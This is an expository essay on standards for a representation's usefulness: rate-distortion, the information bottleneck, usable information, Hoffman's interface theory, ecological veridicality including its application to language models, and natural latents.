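In the four-state world, suppose that the distortion is 1 when the agent gets the first digit wrong and 0 otherwise, and that we allow no distortion. The agent needs at least 1 bit, and the best representation groups the states by first digit. If the distortion depends on the second digit instead, the minimum is still 1 bit, but the agent has to group the states by second digit. If an error in either digit counts, the agent needs 2 bits and all four categories. The distortion function defines the problem for which we calculate the minimum number of bits.

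Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, regard the need to choose a distortion function as the main weakness of rate-distortion theory, since an arbitrary choice of function amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. Their main example is speech, where a transcript contains far fewer bits than the sound recording but keeps all the words. They think it is virtually impossible to write down the correct distortion function for sound, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the sound a listener's brain uses, and the answer depends partly on what the listener heard early in life.

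Their alternative is to name a second variable *Y* that the representation should be informative about, and to minimize

*L = I(R;W) − β I(R;Y)*

The first term counts all the bits the representation keeps, and the second rewards the bits that concern *Y*. *β* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At *β* = 0 the best representation puts everything in one category, and it becomes more detailed as *β* grows.

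Suppose that *Y* is the first digit and *β* is 2. The table gives *L* for five groupings, and lower is better.

| Grouping | Bits kept | *L* if *Y* is the first digit | *L* if *Y* is the second digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By first digit | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| By second digit | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 00 with 10, the others apart | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All four apart | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When we change *Y*, the best grouping becomes one of the worst. Tishby and colleagues note that for a speech signal, *Y* might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and that this choice determines which features are relevant. If we chose the whole world state as *Y*, then for any *β* above 1 we would again be maximizing mutual information with the world.

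Tishby and colleagues' method does have a considerable practical advantage over rate-distortion theory. Once they have fixed *Y* and know how it varies with the signal, they can derive the distortion function instead of inventing it. The result is a standard measure of how far compression shifts the agent's beliefs about *Y*. This helps because people can often name what they want to predict even when they could never write down a distortion function.

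Even with the right *Y*, more bits do not always mean a higher payoff. For the first-digit task, setting 11 apart gives the agent about 0.31 bits about the answer and merging only 00 and 10 gives it 0.5 bits, but in both cases the agent can be right exactly three times in four.

### Code length in feature reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from rewards might not need anyone to specify a target for it. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) looked for a criterion that such an agent could apply to its own experience. The agent needs a map *Φ* that sorts histories of observations, rewards and actions into a manageable number of internal states. Keeping the whole history as the state would lose nothing, but no state would recur, so the agent could not learn from experience.

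Hutter scores a map by how many bits it takes to write down what happened when we describe it in terms of the map's states:

*Cost(Φ) = CL(states given actions) + CL(rewards given states and actions) + CL(Φ)*

*CL* stands for code length. The code assumes that each state depends only on the previous state and action. If the map has very few states, the first term is small, but the second is large because the states don't help predict the rewards. If it has very many states, the rewards are easy to predict, but the states take many bits to describe. The last term penalizes complicated maps. The best map has the lowest total.

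Hutter illustrates this with an agent that watches a series of fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Its reward is twice the previous flip plus the latest one, so it ranges from 0 to 3. He considers maps that keep the last *k* flips and sets the penalty for the map itself to zero. His formulas give these totals for 1,000 flips:

| Flips kept | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
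| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The reward depends on exactly two flips, and the map that keeps two has the shortest code by a clear margin. Keeping a third flip lengthens the code by adding distinctions the agent can't use.

Here the rewards take the place of *Y*, which nobody had to specify. If the agent saw the same 1,000 flips but always got the same reward, the map that keeps nothing would need about 15 bits, and the map that keeps two flips would still need more than 1,000. The best representation would therefore change even though the observations had not. Hutter illustrates the general point with images, whose small details are irrelevant to someone driving a car but can help someone buying a painting tell an original from a copy.

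The best map also depends on how much the agent has experienced. After 16 flips, the same formulas give 38 bits for keeping nothing and 40 for keeping two flips, so an inexperienced agent should choose the coarser map. The formulas are only approximate for such a short history, but the reason for the reversal is general. A detailed map has more probabilities to estimate, so it is better only when the agent has enough data to estimate them well.

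Hutter was not fully satisfied with the criterion. The agent cares about the rewards, but the code must also describe the states, which probably penalizes large maps too heavily. He derived a second version that codes only the rewards, but left open whether minimizing it is the right criterion.

### Usable information

The measures so far give the same result for any two representations that draw the same distinctions, with the partial exception of Hutter's penalty for complicated maps. This is reasonable only for an agent that can translate one code into another without effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They consider someone who has intercepted an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could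 decrypt them, but they are close to useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

Xu and colleagues model the reader's limits with a set *V* of prediction rules that she is able to use. Each rule *f* turns an input *x* into a probability for each value of the target *Y*. The uncertainty that remains is the one that the best available rule leaves:

*H_V(Y|X) = min, over f in V, of the average of −log f(y|x)*

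Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the reader sees *X*:

*I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)*

If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* contains only certain linear rules, usable information is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore *X*, so that usable information is never negative.

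With a limited *V*, processing a signal can increase the information in it. For example, a decrypted message is more useful than the encrypted one to a reader who understands English but cannot break ciphers. Blackwell's theorem implies that the decrypted message is no more useful for any task, because it is a function of the encrypted one, but the theorem assumes a reader who can apply any rule to the signal.

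The four-state world shows that full information is not best for every agent. Suppose an agent receives both digits, which together identify the state, but can only compute a weighted sum of the digits and convert it into a probability. It can name either digit perfectly, but it can't tell whether the digits differ, because no weighting gives 01 and 10 a high total and both 00 and 11 a low one. The best it can do is state a probability of 1/2 every time, so its usable information about this question is 0 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit.

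The states can instead be coded as the first digit and a digit that records whether the original two differ. The new pair still distinguishes all four states, and the agent can now answer the third question perfectly. However, it can no longer name the original second digit, because that digit is 1 exactly when the two new digits differ. So for this agent, which of two representations is more useful can depend on the task, even when both carry full information. The agent could answer every question by storing all three digits, but the extra digit would add no information in the ordinary sense.

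Measuring usable information therefore requires specifying the user as well as a target. Researchers who compare artificial neural networks have come to see this dependence on the user as an advantage. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to the representations inside such networks and stresses that how much information a learner can use depends on the learner's biases and range of models as well as on the representation.

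One recent proposal, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), relies even less on a target. It defines "epiplexity" as the structure in a body of data that an observer with limited computing power can learn, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. The output of a pseudorandom number generator, for example, counts as random even though a short program produces it. The paper reports that estimates of epiplexity track how well systems trained on the data perform on later tasks, which makes it a promising guide to choosing training data without first fixing a task. But the observer's computing limit is part of the definition, so two observers with different limits can get different values from the same data.

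### Lehmann's order

The statistician Erich Lehmann kept Blackwell's approach, which does not produce a single number, but considered fewer tasks. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) describes Lehmann's order alongside Blackwell's. Lehmann's order applies to monotone tasks, in which states and actions each have a natural order, such as the severity of an illness and the dose of a drug, and higher actions are worth more in higher states. One common version of this condition is the single crossing property, which Bhatt (2025) defines in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*: if the higher of two actions is better in some state, it is also better in every higher state. The signals need an order too, so that a higher reading makes higher states relatively more likely.

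One signal ranks above another in Lehmann's order if it is at least as useful for every monotone task. This condition is easier to satisfy than Blackwell's because it covers fewer tasks. Cheng and Kim explain the difference in terms of noise. A garbling adds the same noise in every state. Lehmann's order allows the noise to differ between states, as long as it tends to push readings up more in low states than in high ones. Such noise can only weaken the link between high readings and high states.

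The two gauges that Blackwell's order could not rank are a good test. Their probabilities of reading "high" in the three states were 0, 1/2 and 1 for the good gauge and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 for the noisy one. We can get the noisy gauge from the good one as follows:

- In the lowest state, change "low" to "high" 40% of the time.
- In the middle state, change either reading to the other 30% of the time.
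- In the highest state, change "high" to "low" 30% of the time.

False "high" readings are most common in the lowest state, and false "low" readings are no more common there than in higher states. The noise therefore meets the condition, and Lehmann's order ranks the good gauge first. The bet that prevented a Blackwell ranking loses only in the middle state, so it isn't monotone whichever action we call higher, and Lehmann's order excludes it. This ranking seems right for most people who would buy a gauge.

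Lehmann's order is still incomplete. If we order the four states as 00, 01, 10 and 11, then "is it at least 10?" and "is it 11?" are both monotone tasks. Grouping the states by first digit is better for the first task and separating 11 from the rest is better for the second, so neither grouping ranks above the other. Lehmann's order doesn't cover grouping by second digit, because the categories alternate as we go up the list. Cheng and Kim note that with only two states, Lehmann's order matches Blackwell's on the signals it covers, so restricting the comparison to monotone tasks doesn't let us rank any more of them.

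Cheng and Kim also prove that mutual information, which economists use to measure the cost of information, never contradicts Lehmann's order, whereas some other measures that respect Blackwell's order do. So for agents with monotone tasks, mutual information is better justified as a measure of usefulness than those other measures. But it also ranks pairs that Lehmann's order leaves unranked, and these agents would not all agree on those rankings.

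### What the measures have in common

Each of these standards ranks more pairs than Blackwell's order by assuming something about the task or the user. Liang presents a theorem by the economists Frankel and Kamenica that shows this for a large family of uncertainty measures, including entropy. These measures are zero when the agent is certain of the state, and learning something never increases them on average. For any such measure, there is a decision problem in which the measure equals the payoff the agent loses by not knowing the state. Conversely, the loss in any decision problem is a measure of this kind.

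Anyone who ranks representations by how much they reduce such a measure is therefore ranking them by their value for a particular task, even without having a task in mind. For entropy, the task is to state probabilities under the logarithmic payoff. Choosing another measure means proposing another task, and the mathematical properties of the two measures cannot determine which of those tasks an agent has.

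The theorem doesn't cover usable information or Hutter's code length, but their assumptions are explicit in the choice of *V* and *Y* for the first and in the rewards for the second. Lehmann's order assumes the least and ranks the fewest pairs. These assumptions matter more in practice when the agents are more different. Engineers who all build transcription software can agree that *Y* is the transcript and compare their representations with a single number, but a bee and a person looking at the same red flower have no such *Y* in common.

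## Whether accurate perception is the standard

The bee and the person share no target variable, but they live in the same world. This suggests another standard, that a representation is useful to any agent to the extent that it is true. Unlike payoff, truth does not change from one agent to the next, because the facts about a flower are the same whoever looks at it. Many perception researchers hold some version of this view. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, cite several of them, including Palmer, who wrote in a textbook on vision that "visual perception is useful only if it is reasonably accurate". The usual argument is that animals with more accurate perception left more offspring, so animals today see the world fairly accurately.

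Researchers call an accurate perception "veridical", but they disagree about what accuracy requires. Mark and colleagues define three classes of perceptual strategy, each of which includes the one before:

- A naive realist strategy matches percepts to world states one to one, so the agent perceives everything.
- A critical realist strategy may merge states, but relations among the percepts have to reflect relations among the states. If an agent sees some quantities of food as green and others as red, for example, every "green" quantity must be larger than every "red" one.
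- An interface strategy can be any mapping from states to percepts.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) call a strategy veridical if it preserves order, as a critical realist's strategy does. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva (2026) calls an encoding fully veridical if it maps different world states to different representations.

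The same perception can be accurate under one of these definitions and inaccurate under another. An agent that divides eleven quantities into "low" and "high" preserves their order but merges most of them, while one that gives each quantity its own label, in a scrambled order, keeps them all distinct but loses the order. If an agent can translate freely, renaming its categories makes no difference, so order matters only because it restricts which states can share a category.

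### Interface theory

The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perceptions that track payoffs, whether or not they reflect the structure of the world. He calls this the interface theory of perception, after a computer's desktop. Two files can appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in different parts of the disk, and the desktop is easier to use because it hides where they are stored.

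Berke and colleagues explain interface theory with a frog that lays its eggs in pools of brackish water. The eggs hatch only if the salinity is near an intermediate value. Pools that are too salty or too fresh are equally bad, so a frog that perceives them as the same loses nothing. According to the theory, selection should therefore produce a frog that perceives how good a pool is rather than how salty it is.

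Suppose the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 in the four-state world are four levels of salinity, from fresh to very salty, and eggs hatch only at the two middle levels. Eggs then hatch exactly when the two digits differ. A frog with room for two categories can always predict hatching correctly if it groups the middle levels together and the extremes together. If its categories have to preserve the order of the levels, it can only divide the scale at one point, and wherever the frog divides it, its predictions are right at most three times in four.

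The argument depends on the shape of the payoff. If eggs did better the saltier the water, categories that tracked payoff would also preserve the order of salinity. Interface theorists can reply that such steady payoffs are rare. Dalla Riva cites a proof that the chance of a payoff function preserving an order, or various other mathematical structures, approaches zero as the number of states grows. For example, four salinity levels with different payoffs can be ranked by payoff in 24 ways, and the payoff rises or falls steadily with salinity in only two of them. For eleven levels, it does so in two of about 40 million. But this count gives equal weight to payoffs that jump wildly between neighbouring salinities, which few real payoffs do.

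In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash answer critics with a much stronger claim, that space, time and physical objects are the wrong terms for describing reality at all. One of those critics objects that if this were true, nobody could know it. The models on both sides can't settle this, because each starts from a list of world states that the modeller already knows. They can test only the weaker claim that selection favours percepts tuned to payoff.

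### Competition between perceptual strategies

Mark and colleagues tested the weaker claim with evolutionary games, in which each strategy's payoff determines its share of the next generation. In the simplest game, pairs of agents choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. A "simple" agent sees a territory as green if its food exceeds some boundary and as red otherwise, and takes a green one if it can. The simple agent chooses first because seeing less takes less time. Both agents use energy for each bit they process, and the simple agent processes 3 bits while the truth agent processes about 20.

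The simple agent drove the truth agent to extinction for most positions of the boundary. The paper's formulas help explain why. With the best boundary, at about 58 units, the simple agent averages about 70 units when it chooses first. The best of the three territories is worth 75.5 units on average, so perfect vision would add fewer than six units even for an agent that always chose first.

Both agents in this game are realists, because green always means more food than red. Mark and colleagues therefore ran a second game in which the payoff peaks at a quantity of 50 and falls on both sides, like the frog's. They compared the truth strategy with two strategies that have three categories each. The critical realist divides the scale into three consecutive bands. The interface strategy has one category for the middle of the scale, one for the bands on either side of it, and one for both extremes.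 The table gives each strategy's average payoff against an interface opponent.

| Strategy | Information is free | Information costs truth 10% of its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 61.38 |
| Critical realist | 59.05 | 58.66 |

The truth strategy beats the interface strategy when using information doesn't reduce its payoff, as we would expect from Blackwell's theorem. It loses once using information reduces its expected payoff by a little over 4%. This threshold is lower in more complex environments, at 2.8% with 30 territories and 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

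These thresholds show that a distinction has to be useful enough to justify the effort of making it, which a defender of accurate perception can accept. The comparison between the two strategies with three categories is more damaging, because both require the same effort and the interface strategy still does better. Mark and colleagues conclude only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, and they list many simplifications, such as an environment that never changes.

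Hoffman makes a more general claim in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), that veridical perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. Part of this is true by definition. Interface strategies include all the realist ones, so the best interface strategy cannot be worse than the best realist one. How often it is strictly better depends on the payoffs.

### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

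Prakash and colleagues generalized the argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). Their theorem compares two strategies. One infers the state of the world from its percept and acts on that estimate. The other chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff, without estimating the true state. They prove that the second strategy consistently does better.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pool is worth 10 to the frog at the ideal salinity, 8 slightly above or below it, and 0 further away. The frog has to choose between two pools:

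- Pool A has a 40% chance of being ideal, a 30% chance of being far too fresh and a 30% chance of being far too salty.
- Pool B has a 40% chance of being far too fresh, a 30% chance of being slightly too fresh and a 30% chance of being slightly too salty.

A frog that acts on the most likely state treats A as ideal and B as worthless, so it chooses A, which is worth 4 on average. A frog that compares expected payoffs chooses B, which is worth 4.8.

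Both frogs have the same information about the pools. The first does worse because it reduces its information to a single best guess and ignores how likely the guess is to be wrong. No strategy can have a higher expected payoff than one that maximizes expected payoff on the same information. So the example gives a good reason not to act on best guesses, but it doesn't show that an agent would be better off with a less accurate representation. If the frog could measure the salinity exactly, the two strategies would make equally good choices.

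The theorem also holds the payoff function fixed. Berke and colleagues focus on the simulations and note that the mathematical proofs on Hoffman's side make the same key assumptions. Yet Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, stress that fitness depends on the organism, its current state and the type of action, as well as on the world. A frog that is sometimes hungry and sometimes ready to lay eggs therefore has at least two payoff functions for the same pools.

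### Several tasks and one perceptual system

Berke and colleagues extend the frog example by supposing that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog that sees only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs" can't tell fresh pools from very salty ones, so it often looks for food in the wrong place.

The frog may need this distinction even for its eggs if it has more actions to choose from. Dalla Riva recounts an earlier objection about homeostasis, the regulation of an animal's internal conditions. An animal that perceives only that some level is wrong does not know whether to raise or lower it. If the frog could move towards fresher or saltier water, "too salty" and "too fresh" would call for opposite actions. The original example works partly because the frog can only accept or reject a pool.

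The argument in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) relies on signals that are useful only in combination. In the four-state world, for example, an agent needs both digits to tell whether they differ, and either digit alone is no help. Tuning a one-digit sensor only to the payoff that its own readings predict would therefore not favor keeping those readings distinct, even though the agent needs distinct readings from both sensors to compare the digits. This reply applies more to the parts of a perceptual system than to its final output, because once the agent has combined the two digits, it can forget them and keep only the answer.

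Hoffman and Singh had already considered organisms with more than one fitness function. Berke and colleagues quote them as seeing "no principled reason why" more functions should produce accurate perception, though Hoffman and Singh left the question open until someone had built detailed models. Berke and colleagues built such a model using a genetic algorithm, a program that copies successful strategies with small random changes.

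The world in their model contains 11 resources, numbered in order. A perceptual strategy colours each resource either red or green, which gives 2,048 possible strategies. A strategy counts as veridical if all the red resources come before all the green ones or the other way round, and only about 1% of the strategies qualify. Each simulation then works as follows:

1. It starts with 1,000 agents that have random strategies.
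2. In each of 100 rounds, an agent sees the colours of between 2 and 11 resources and has to choose one. It knows the current payoff function, works out which colour has the higher expected payoff, and picks a resource of that colour.
3. Agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff. Each of the 11 colours in an offspring's strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing.
4. The process repeats for 1,500 generations.

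An agent can change how it responds to red and green when the payoff function changes, but it can't change which resources look red. Berke and colleagues excluded payoff functions that rise or fall steadily, because those would trivially favour veridical strategies. They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions and ran 1,000 simulations for each. The table gives some of the results.

| Payoff functions | Simulations in which the most common strategy was veridical |
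|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, the model largely reproduces Hoffman's result. The increase from one function to five is small, and few animals have 2,000 unrelated goals. However, the functions were random, so many of them were similar. Further simulations used only two functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were nearly identical, 90% of simulations produced non-veridical strategies. When they overlapped by about half, 91% produced veridical ones, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did.

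These veridical strategies are still very coarse. In the simulations with 2,000 functions, 82% of the final agents divided the scale near the middle, into five resources of one colour and six of the other. Such an agent cannot tell resource 1 from resource 5. The two-function result arises because two single-peaked payoff functions that hardly overlap must peak in different parts of the scale, which makes one cut between the peaks useful for both. Berke and colleagues report that the pattern does not depend on the exact number of resources or colours. It does depend on neighbouring resources having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly from one resource to the next, the researchers would expect no strategy to have an advantage.

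A supporter of interface theory could average the payoff functions into one and argue that perception tracks the average. Berke and colleagues reply that an animal has to act on the payoff that applies at the moment. A pool with a high average payoff across eggs and food may be useless to a frog that is hungry now.

A better response is that an animal could have a different interface for each goal, so that the same pool looks different to a frog when it is hungry. Berke and colleagues think that human vision does not work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, which suggests that knowledge and goals have little influence on what people see. Their argument depends on this view, which they acknowledge is controversial. Their conclusion also varies by species, and they suggest that a dung beetle may have so few goals that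 interface theory describes it well.

### Ecological veridicality

Berke and colleagues showed by simulation that varied tasks favour order-preserving strategies, but they did not prove anything about which distinctions an agent should keep. Dalla Riva's preprint, first posted in March 2026 and not yet peer-reviewed, offers a general theory of which distinctions to keep.

His agents have a single encoding for all their tasks, although they can use it differently in each. A task assigns a number to every world state, and the agent has to estimate that number from its percept. The task ecology is the distribution of tasks that the agent faces. For two world states *w* and *v*, the task distance is the average squared difference between their values:

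*σ²(w, v) = average over tasks f of (f(w) − f(v))²*

The distance between two states is zero if almost every task in the ecology gives them the same value. An encoding is ecologically veridical if it merges only states at distance zero from each other.

Dalla Riva measures how well an encoding works by its average squared error when the agent makes the best possible estimates. He shows that this error depends only on which states the encoding merges:

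*error = ½ Σ over categories C of [1/p(C)] Σ over w, v in C of p(w) p(v) σ²(w, v)*

The main theorem is that an encoding is perfect for the ecology if and only if it is ecologically veridical. This follows because every term is zero or positive and every state has a positive probability, so the total is zero exactly when every merged pair has a task distance of zero. A perfect encoding therefore needs at least as many categories as there are groups of states that are equivalent for the tasks. The agent may also distinguish between states within a group, but this does not reduce its error.

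The frog illustrates the theorem. If its only task is to judge whether eggs will hatch, it can merge 00 with 11 and 01 with 10 and make no error. Suppose it must also judge whether a pool is in the fresher half of the scale, and the two tasks are equally common. The new task distinguishes the levels within each merged pair, so each pair now has a task distance of 1/2 and contributes 1/16 to the error, for a total of 1/8. Together the two tasks distinguish all four levels, so only an encoding that keeps all four apart is perfect. Dalla Riva also proves that adding tasks can increase the number of necessary distinctions but never reduce it.

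For a single task, an encoding that merges all states of equal value is perfect, but so is one that keeps every state apart. The theorem therefore supports Hoffman's claim that selection need not favour truth. Selection favours a less accurate encoding only if distinctions carry a penalty or the agent has too few categories to keep every state apart.

Berke and colleagues' agents were in the second situation, with two colours for 11 resources, so they could not be fully veridical in Dalla Riva's sense. The best they could do was find the two-category grouping with the least error. In Dalla Riva's simulations with the same numbers of colours and resources, the average error ended at about 0.08 whether agents faced 1 task per generation or 1,000. This differs from Berke and colleagues' result, probably because Dalla Riva's agents faced newly drawn tasks in every generation, so even a lineage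 with one task per generation eventually faced many.

When there are too few categories, choosing the best encoding also requires an assumption about which kind of error matters. With two categories and the frog's two tasks, grouping by whether eggs hatch and setting 11 apart from the rest both give an average of 75% correct yes-or-no answers. If the frog instead makes numerical estimates and we measure squared error, the first grouping has an error of 1/8 and the second 1/6.

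Dalla Riva's definition of a task also differs from one based on actions and payoffs. Suppose eggs hatch 60% of the time at one middle level and 80% at the other. A frog needs to tell the two levels apart to estimate the hatching rate, but it may not need to if it is only deciding whether to lay its eggs in the pool in front of it, because laying could be the best choice at both levels. Ecological veridicality can therefore require distinctions that would never change what the agent does.

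Even when an encoding is optimal in theory, evolution may not produce it. Dalla Riva proves that, under his assumptions, selection leads towards the best encoding that mutations can reach, which may not be the best overall. He also simulated populations of 500 agents with enough categories to distinguish all 11 states. In the task ecology where even the closest two states were far apart, about 65% of agents ended up fully veridical. When the smallest distance was about a fifth as large, about 15% did, and at smaller distances almost none did. The average error was low in every case. Selection had little effect on distinctions that barely mattered, although an encoding without them is imperfect under the theorem.

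### Next-token prediction

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Dalla Riva applies the same idea to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Each context is a task. Every world state *W* makes some next tokens more likely than others, and the representation *R* determines which states the model can distinguish. The model's loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic payoff that led to mutual information, but the agent now predicts a token *Y* in a context *C* instead of the world state.

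The excess-loss theorem gives the lowest loss that is possible with a given representation:

*lowest loss = H(Y|C,W) + I(Y;W|C,R)*

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even given the exact world state. The second is the excess loss, which is the information about the next token that merging states discards. The model's best prediction for merged states is the average of their next-token probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is. This average matches every state's probabilities only if those probabilities are all the same, so the excess loss is zero exactly when the merged states give the same predictions in practically every training context.

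Suppose a model merges two equally likely states. In one training context out of 1,000, the next token is always "yes" in the first state and always "no" in the second. In all other contexts, the two states give the same predictions. Because the model can't tell the states apart, its best prediction in that one context is a probability of 1/2 for each answer. This raises its loss by one bit there, or 0.001 bits per prediction on average, so training only weakly favors separating the states. If the context never appeared in training, training wouldn't favor separating them at all. But if the context made up half of the model's actual use, merging the states would raise its loss by 0.5 bits per prediction. A model can therefore be optimal for its training data and still lack distinctions that its users need.

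The theory requires a fixed encoding, and Dalla Riva argues that a language model has one as long as nobody changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A prompt changes the model's input but not the function it applies to that input. If two world states lead to the same output after every possible prompt, then by definition no prompt can help the model tell them apart, assuming the evidence about the world state stays the same. A prompt that adds new evidence could still help. Asking a model to reason step by step may also help it use a distinction it already has. Retraining the model separately for each task breaks the assumption of a fixed encoding, because each task can then have its own, as Hoffman's argument requires.

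Dalla Riva tested the theory on small transformers, which have the same basic architecture as large language models. The world states were languages, and the texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. As he added contexts from *Alice* and the *Manifesto*, the number of groups of languages that the contexts distinguished rose from 1 to 2, 3 and then 5. The excess loss he calculated from these texts matched the theorem exactly, but since the theorem is a mathematical identity, this mainly confirms that he did the calculation correctly. The behaviour of the trained models is better evidence. Dalla Riva reports that they failed as predicted when they had to make distinctions that their training tasks did not require, and that a second set of tasks could restore the missing distinctions. He presents these models as laboratory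 organisms and does not claim that they represent the largest current systems.

The second set of tasks matters because developers judge language models by test results and users' preferences as well as by how well they predict text, and use these evaluations to decide which models to keep and develop further. Dalla Riva suggests that whether a proof is valid or a program is correct may have little effect on the next token but a large effect on such evaluations. A representation can be ecologically veridical for prediction but not for evaluation, so even one model can have more than one standard.

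### Which distinctions count as accurate

Ecological veridicality gives every agent with a fixed encoding, whether a bee, a frog or a language model, the same rule, which is to merge two states only if none of its tasks treats them differently. This is more informative than "more distinctions are never worse", because it identifies the distinctions an agent can safely drop. But the best encoding depends on the agent's tasks, so we cannot use the rule to find it until we specify the ecology. In the four-state world, a frog that only lays eggs needs two categories, but one that also looks for food needs four.

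One could try to remove this dependence by choosing an ecology that contains every possible task. Every pair of states would then differ for some task, so ecological veridicality would become full veridicality. This would bring back the full-information standard and its limitations.

Berke and colleagues argue that people come close to this case because they have so many goals, and so perceive the world largely as it is. But someone can have many goals and still not need to tell every pair of states apart. Two red flowers that differ only in the ultraviolet light they reflect may look the same to a person, however many things the person wants to do with flowers. Failing to see the difference would be a problem for a bee that has to tell them apart, but it may not be a mistake for the person.

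Usefulness in this account still requires accuracy about some things, and an agent's tasks determine which ones. An agent whose tasks require it to distinguish two states has to detect a real difference between them, and it will do worse at those tasks if it is wrong about which state it is in. If two agents' tasks require the same distinction, both agents need to make it, even if one is an animal and the other a program. The more their tasks overlap, the more distinctions they need to share.

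## Whether different agents come to represent the world alike

If agents need to share distinctions only where their tasks overlap, agents with very different tasks may have little in common. But there may be only a few summaries of the world worth keeping, whatever an agent wants to do. For example, someone who measures the air at one end of a room to predict how it will behave at the other end can ignore almost everything about its many molecules except their temperature. Temperature is a good summary because of how gases behave, so it would be just as good for someone with a different goal. The researcher John Wentworth calls the general version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. If he is right, even agents with different goals could share a standard based on their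 environment.

Human language gives some evidence that different agents come to represent the world alike. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. But two models can make exactly the same predictions and still use completely different internal variables, a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's.

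### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose an agent observes two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*. A latent variable *Λ* is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for an agent that knows *Λ*, *X₁* gives no further information about *X₂*. In symbols, *P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)*.
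- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out *Λ*, so *Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)* for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*.

For example, suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18 or 22 degrees, and each of several thermometers independently shows the right temperature with probability 0.9. We divide the thermometers into two equal groups, whose readings are *X₁* and *X₂*. Temperature meets the mediation condition exactly, because someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the errors in one group from the errors in the other. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by how much entropy the latent still has after the agent sees one of the observations.

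| Thermometers in each group | Uncertainty left about the temperature (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.005 |

With nine thermometers in each group, temperature is very nearly a natural latent. Other candidates do worse. The full list of the first group's readings mediates perfectly, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second group, whose readings have different errors. A constant is easy to work out from either group, but it does not explain why the two groups tend to agree.

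Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from each observation separately and the observations are independent once we know its value. In the four-state world, we can treat the two digits as the observations. When all four states are equally likely, the digits are independent and the only natural latent is a constant, so the theory gives no reason to prefer grouping by the first digit over grouping by the second. If only 00 and 11 occurred, the digit they share would be a natural latent. If all four states occurred but the digits matched 90% of the time, no exact natural latent would exist, because only a constant can be calculated with certainty from each digit separately, and knowing a constant would not make the digits independent.

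### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X₁* and *X₂*. Each has a latent variable that mediates between the two observations, but the latents may otherwise be completely different. The theorem states that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

In the exact case, a short argument shows why Bob's latent must determine Alice's:

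1. Alice's latent is natural, so someone could calculate it from *X₁* alone or from *X₂* alone and would always get the same answer.
2. Bob's latent mediates, so once we fix its value, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent.
3. The two calculated answers are then independent as well, but they are still always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So once we fix the value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent has only one possible value.

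For the converse, Bob can use either *X₁* or *X₂* as his latent, since someone who already knows an observation learns nothing more from seeing it again. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so her latent has to be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

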